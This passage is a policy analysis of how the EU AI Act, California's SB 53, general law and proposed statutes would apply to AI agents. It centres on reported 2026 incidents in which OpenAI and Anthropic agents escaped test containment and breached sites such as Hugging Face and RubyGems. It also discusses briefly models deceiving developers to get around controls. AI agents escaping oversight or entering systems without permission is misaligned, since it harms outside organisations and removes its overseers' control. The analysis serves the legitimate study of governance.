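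Scannell's reading fits the wording better when a company has never released the model. The Commission has a stronger case if the model was already on sale, because Article 2(8) excludes only work done before a model goes on sale. According to Faisal, Anthropic's three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. If Anthropic was already offering either of the named models in the EU when the incident happened, it would be hard to call that test pre-release. The Act could then cover this kind of accident for one model but not for another.

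### Agents at work inside the company

Developers also use their models internally for ordinary work, which is different from testing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and developers now use agents to write code and help build the next model.

Pistillo argues that the AI Act covers much of companies' internal use of AI agents. A company that gives its staff an agent has arguably put a system into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, the model inside that system then counts as placed on the market, even though nobody outside the company can buy it. The exemption for scientific research would not apply if the agents were working on a commercial product, because research would not be their sole purpose.

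This argument has two difficulties. First, the recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Developers and regulators could disagree about whether building the next model is essential to selling it. Second, the definition requires own use "in the Union", and a developer may run its agents only in California. Pistillo suggests relying on another clause, which covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. But that clause might not apply to an agent whose only output is code for an unfinished model.

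### The incident OpenAI did not report

Providers of models with systemic risk must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay", a duty that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes from Article 55. DLA Piper (2025) sets out what makes an incident serious. The AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- Death or serious harm to someone's health
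- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- Serious harm to property or the environment

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, though Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that it may not have had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal researchers Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded that the incident was reportable but that future ones might not be.

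A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had not reported the earlier incident at RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers had made it public. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

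Soares says the Act required the missing report, but Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require one. A four-day suspension is not irreversible, so the Commission would probably have to argue that RubyGems suffered serious harm to property or that the agents breached someone's fundamental rights. Because the definition depends on the harm an agent causes, an agent that escapes and then does nothing harmful may not create a duty to report, although regulators would certainly want to know about the escape.

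### What the Commission has done so far

In August 2026 the European Commission announced that it had started enforcing AI Act rules. It mentioned agents as one use of general-purpose models, and AI acting outside human control as one of the risks the rules address (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control. There Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had sent requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break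 out of.

Euronews reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had supplied voluntarily were not enough. Stan notes that refusing such a request can itself lead to a fine, so a company that thinks the Act does not apply still takes a risk by not answering.

In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act, and only a court can finally settle whether the Act applied.

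### California covers internal use

California's SB 53 avoids the dispute over release dates. Developers above its compute and revenue thresholds must publish a plan that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. Pistillo contrasts this with the AI Act, which does not expressly cover models in internal use.

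SB 53 also describes the kind of behaviour later seen in 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing reported about Hugging Face suggests harm on that scale.

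SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow too. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face incident probably did not qualify on either ground, although the second depends on exactly what the agents did. SB 53 covers the right stage of development, but it might not have led to a report of this incident. The AI Act covers less severe harm, but may not apply at that stage.

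### Suing under general law

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A legal nonprofit had already sued under the state's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls that case completely without merit. Bot Mutiny also cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

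These cases are a good test of Dickinson's argument that general law already covers most harm from new technology. General law has an advantage here because it can hold a company responsible for carelessness with a product the company has never sold. A chemical company whose experimental product leaks into a river could not defend itself by saying the product was still in development.

Other parts of general law fit agents less well. California's computer crime law mainly punishes people who "knowingly" enter a computer system without permission. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that the company's general knowledge of the risk was enough.

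A negligence claim avoids that problem, but the court would have to decide what safeguards a reasonable developer would have used, and the industry has few settled practices for comparison. Earlier incidents could help the state. If OpenAI knew in May what its agents had done at RubyGems, it would struggle to argue that the July incident was unforeseeable.

General law also depends on somebody bringing a case. According to Faisal, OpenAI disclosed on 1 October that it had warned over 100 organisations of possible access by its agents. Most of those organisations probably lost too little to justify a lawsuit, so the state's case matters more than their private claims would. But the state's case began four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years.

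European law has similar gaps. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want an escape to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim under it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several other laws that apply to agents, including data protection and cybersecurity laws. Data protection law looks the most useful for escapes because it applies to the handling of personal data whether or not a company is selling anything.

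### More than one model, provider and release

The AI Act's rules for models work best when one provider finishes a model, assesses it and releases it on a known date. Agents often do not fit that pattern, because a company can connect an old model to a bank account or an email system and change its risks considerably without training anything new.

Assessing each model separately can also miss what many copies do together. More than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's controls during the July tests, according to Faisal. Testing one agent might not have revealed how they would behave as a group.

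Responsibility can be divided between a model's provider and an outside tester even during a test. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with its testing partner had given its models internet access when they were supposed to be isolated. The AI Act places the main duties on the provider and has no specific role for an outside tester, although the tester may control the environment meant to contain the model. Anthropic could reasonably remain responsible for choosing and supervising its partner, but if regulators require more outside testing, they will need to know who is responsible for containment.

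The AI Office's strongest powers have the same limits. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but this does little about a model that was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify what safeguards they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company fixes the problem. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the necessary powers but needs more political support, money and technical expertise to use them.

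## How could rules for future agents be drafted?

Drafters could attach duties to an agent's model, to the software, tools and accounts connected to it, or to the companies responsible for them. Since 2025, lawyers and researchers have proposed nearly all of these options, mainly because rules for models don't suit agents well.

### Where does the model end?

The EU AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems, so someone has to define the boundary between a model and a system. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers, laws and technical standards for definitions. They found 83 for an AI system or a related term but only 43 for a model, and many of the 43 defined a model only by its place in a system.

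Their own proposal defines a model as its architecture and trained parameters, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. This works well for a simple chatbot. An agent's abilities depend much more on the other components, such as its memory, its tools and the program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step. Developers call this surrounding software scaffolding. Better scaffolding can make an agent far more capable without any change to the model.

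Suppose two AI office assistants learn that a customer pays invoices on Fridays. One saves a note in a file, and the other adjusts its parameters. The customer sees the same behaviour from both, but only the second assistant's model has changed. A law that required a new assessment of every changed model would apply only to the second.

The boundary between a model and the system built on it has already mattered in practice. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because the app's own components had drawn out the content. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked the ChatGPT system over the personal data OpenAI had used to train its underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, although the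 model may still have contained the data.

### Duties on the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company that develops the AI, so that nobody would need to decide whether an update counts as a new model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models and systems, and to report before making any especially risky decision.

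A company-wide rule can also deal with dangerous combinations of systems. A developer might have a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass its own assessment, but the agent could get that knowledge by querying the model.

Spending is probably a better trigger than revenue for regulating young companies. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on research and sold nothing would be covered by Ball and Ramakrishnan's text but would avoid the heaviest duties in California's SB 53, which start at $500 million in revenue.

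A developer could try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that laws aimed at large developers, such as California's and New York's, may miss highly capable agents from smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the largest developers to need special rules in any case, but admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems that many firms can build.

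### Permissions and supervision

Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look at an agent's surroundings, including its tools and permissions. An agent that can pay invoices is more dangerous than one that uses the same model but can only read a calendar. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend targeting uses and impacts. They expect rules for a general-purpose model itself to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because the model's different uses have little in common except technical properties such as its size.

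The software company Dayos has voluntarily tried something like this with an agent that handles its staff's IT requests, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles 60 percent of requests without an engineer, including password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30 percent and does not handle the rest, such as security changes. A law could require similar sorting for agents that make payments or handle medical records.

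Permissions are harder to list for an agent that controls a browser, mouse and keyboard, because it can do almost anything an employee can do at a computer. A permission rule would also burden very many ordinary businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that covered AI used in employment and other important decisions. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media.

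Rules could also define regulated agents by what they may do unsupervised. IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (what it can do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself). It describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing. A law could apply its strictest duties to agents that can delete records or spend money without approval.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system already mentions "varying levels of autonomy", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that this covers agents whether or not a person approves each action. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that an agent's autonomy is not a level or a slider, because the agent works out its own path by repeatedly choosing actions and tools. This is a fair criticism of trying to measure autonomy inside the agent, but an inspector can still check whether the software requires a person's approval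 before it sends a payment.

The approval may mean little, though. An employee who receives 200 requests an hour has 18 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. A regulator could use the same figures to check whether people are actually supervising the agent.

### Earlier duties and other ways of counting

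Duties could also begin before release, which would avoid the EU's dispute about agents that escaped during tests. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers often use versions of their models with fewer safeguards internally, and may let them change company code or start training runs. California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines "extensively", a key word for deciding which use counts.

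A duty that began at internal use would still leave out the research and testing that come first. One that began with training would cover both, but it would be hard to enforce because outsiders such as customers and journalists can notice problems with a public product but cannot see an internal one. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to supervise these systems but can get it only by supervising them. Nuclear regulators avoid this by keeping inspectors at the plants.

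Compute thresholds could count inference as well as training, since extra inference can make up for a smaller training run. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high inference compute into the training compute it replaces. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as a 10^26 FLOP model if its extra inference was worth a 100-fold increase in training compute.

Somebody would have to measure that inference. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found that the basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. The measures work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and none was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities. They are also much weaker when people run open models on their own machines, and checking individual requests threatens users' privacy.

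A threshold could instead rise by formula, like the one Kumar and Manning tested. If a regulator reset it every three months, as in their example, developers would know the current threshold, but a long training run might start under one threshold and finish under another. The formula would also miss an agent that improved through better tools. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to ask a federal AI centre for an evolving definition based on dangerous capabilities. This would suit agents better if the centre could measure those capabilities reliably.

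### Expiry dates and voluntary guidance

Most of the main provisions in the Great American AI Act, a draft bill released in June 2026, would expire after three years, though Congress could renew most of them. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, explains that a sunset clause like this can also set an evaluation period, the criteria for judging the law and the majority needed to extend it.

A sunset clause forces lawmakers to decide whether to keep a law, which might have helped with the 180-day email rule that Congress never removed. But it also lets opponents end a law by doing nothing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that the bill would build a large system of audits and technical expertise, only for it to be dismantled. The audits would start after one year and happen twice a year, leaving time for about four rounds before the law expired.

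A rule could be drafted to become stricter if nobody revised it. Companies would then have a reason to ask for a revision, as computer makers did when American export limits fell behind their products.

Guidance without legal force is the easiest kind of rule to revise. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government statement, announced IMDA's framework on 22 January. IMDA published a new version on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version also covers risks from groups of agents, such as pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without being told to. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

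*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, gives the main reason to doubt voluntary rules. It says that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. This is stronger evidence against letting developers regulate themselves than against Singapore's framework, which mostly advises companies that use agents. Those companies have their own reasons to avoid an expensive mistake.

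### Three hypothetical cases

These invented cases test where each proposal would apply:

- The swarm: A start-up that spends $200 million a year trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It runs a thousand agents on the model, which cooperate to look for security flaws in clients' networks.
- The laboratory agent: A developer that spends $5 billion a year trains a model with 10^27 FLOP. It uses the model only internally, in an agent that writes code and starts training runs.
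- The learner: A developer that spends $2 billion a year sells an office assistant trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Every night the assistant adjusts its parameters using another 5 × 10^21 FLOP, so no version is final.

The table assumes the fixed compute thresholds are 10^25 FLOP. The formula sets its threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute, or 10^26 FLOP.

| Proposal | Swarm | Laboratory agent | Learner |
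|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on companies spending over $1 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duties based on permissions | Only if added together | If internal use counts | Yes |
| Duties based on unsupervised action | Unclear | If internal use counts | Yes |
| Duties from the start of training, above the threshold | No | Yes | Perhaps after 200 days |
| Threshold that includes extra inference | Only if added together | If internal use counts | Perhaps after 200 days |
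| Threshold that rises by formula | No | If internal use counts | No |
| Voluntary guidance | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

Review dates are not in the table because they determine when a rule changes, while the rule itself determines who is covered.

The swarm could escape a rule based on permissions by following good safety advice. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one "all-powerful" agent. The start-up might let one agent read passwords and another run code, and neither would have enough permissions for the rule to cover it. A law could count the combined permissions of agents that work together, but it would then have to define "working together" for cases where agents from different companies exchange messages.

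It is also unclear whether the swarm acts unsupervised. An employee might approve a plan, and the agents might then take 50,000 steps to carry it out. The answer depends on whether the law requires approval of the plan or of each step.

The inference rule has a similar problem. Each agent may use an ordinary amount of compute for its own part of the work, so none has any extra to count. If the law treats the swarm as one system, a thousand times the usual inference is three orders of magnitude. By Ord's rule of thumb, that is worth 2.1 orders of magnitude of training compute:

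5 × 10^24 × 10^2.1 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 60 times the threshold. But Ord's rule applies to a model working longer on a task, and a thousand agents may waste much of their effort repeating each other's work.

The learner starts 10^24 FLOP below the fixed threshold. If the law counts learning after release as training, the learner reaches the threshold after 200 days at 5 × 10^21 FLOP a night. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such training is hard to define. If a model learned while it worked, a law might have to count all the compute used to run it, and almost any popular product would eventually reach the threshold.

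Under the formula, the assistant could become more capable every night and still fall further below the threshold. Its total training compute grows by about 20 percent in its first year, while the compute used to train the largest models has been growing several-fold.

A permission rule works well for an assistant that keeps learning, because its permissions can stay the same when its parameters change. Any safety assessment would still go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. For this assistant, the assumptions could fail within days, so it would also need continuous monitoring.

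Voluntary guidance is the only option that addresses all three cases without special wording. IMDA can leave the definition of an agent loose because no one will be fined over it.

### A sample clause

A drafter could combine a duty based on purpose, a numerical presumption and a deadline for revision. An invented example might read:

1. Anyone who trains or runs AI agents must take reasonable care to prevent them from entering computer systems without the owner's permission. This duty applies before and after release.
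2. Agents that work towards a common goal count as one group. If a group uses more than 10^20 FLOP of inference compute in a day, a court or regulator shall presume that reasonable care includes a containment plan tested by an independent expert. The operator may prove that less is enough.
3. By 1 January 2029, and every two years after that, the regulator must publish a new number or evidence that the current one still serves the purpose of paragraph 1. If it does neither, the number halves.

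The first paragraph specifies a harm and does not depend on a technique, a release date or the size of a model. The number in the second is meant to cover the swarm. If the swarm's model has 100 billion parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, so an agent that handles a million tokens a day uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The swarm has a thousand such agents, which puts it over the limit because the limit equals the daily compute of 500.

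The presumption would probably miss the laboratory agent, which may be the most dangerous of the three. If its model has two trillion parameters and the agent handles five million tokens a day, it would use 2 × 10^19 FLOP a day, a fifth of the limit. The general duty would still apply, but the developer would decide for itself what reasonable care meant, at least until something went wrong. The rules could let the regulator designate individual agents, as the European Commission can designate models, but the regulator would first have to learn that this agent existed.

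The start-up could also drop below the limit without making its swarm any safer. If it switched to an equally capable model with 20 billion parameters, the same thousand agents would use 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Or it could divide the agents into three groups with slightly different goals.

Halving the limit after each missed deadline would partly offset such gains in efficiency, but it could go too far. If the regulator missed all five deadlines from 2029 to 2037, the limit would fall to a thirty-second of its original value, equivalent to about 16 of the original agents. A small accountancy firm might then need an independently tested containment plan. A cautious regulator could avoid this by publishing a few pages every two years in defence of the existing limit. The regulator could change only the limit's value, so the legislature would have to choose another measure if compute stopped being a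 useful sign of danger.

Even the part that names the harm has problems. The phrase "without the owner's permission" resembles wording in the American computer crime law that courts disputed for decades. It also wouldn't cover an agent that has permission to use a customer's bank account and empties it by mistake. The learner's problem is that the expert may have tested the containment plan in March on an agent that behaves differently by June.

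### The case for waiting

Lawmakers would know more about several of these problems if they waited a few years. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft bill with a three-year national "learning period" meant to avoid a patchwork of precautionary AI rules. It would also require transparency about the most advanced systems and strengthen the role of the common law, the rules judges develop case by case.

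The argument is fairly strong for agents. IMDA says there is no consensus on what an AI agent is, and its guidance needed substantial additions within four months. A legislature that had copied the January version into a statute would already have an outdated law. Detailed rules about permissions or supervision would reflect the products of 2026, just as the autodialer definition reflected the equipment of 1991.

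Lawmakers can start collecting information while they wait to write detailed rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of AI regulation, at least for now, may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Reporting requirements would help with this, and a legislature could repeal them without much disruption.

Waiting does little harm when people can undo what an agent did, such as ordering too much paper. It does far more harm when an agent publishes medical records or damages a power grid, because a court can award compensation but cannot reverse what happened. The delay would also be longer than the learning period. If American lawmakers waited three years and then took as long as the EU did after ChatGPT's release, enforcement would start in about 2033. If progress continued at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic's models, the three years of waiting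 alone would bring about as much progress as six years at the earlier rate.

Some harms have already come quickly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases that month of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, but Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

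Governments may also improvise when they have no suitable law. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic announced on 12 June that an export control order barred all foreign nationals from using its newest models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it suspended the models for everyone. Cato is usually wary of regulation, but it would prefer a predictable law to such orders. A company that lobbies to delay legislation may therefore get rules that are harder to plan for.

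Congress now has more ambitious options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement alone would not cover the laboratory agent, because its developer never plans to release it.
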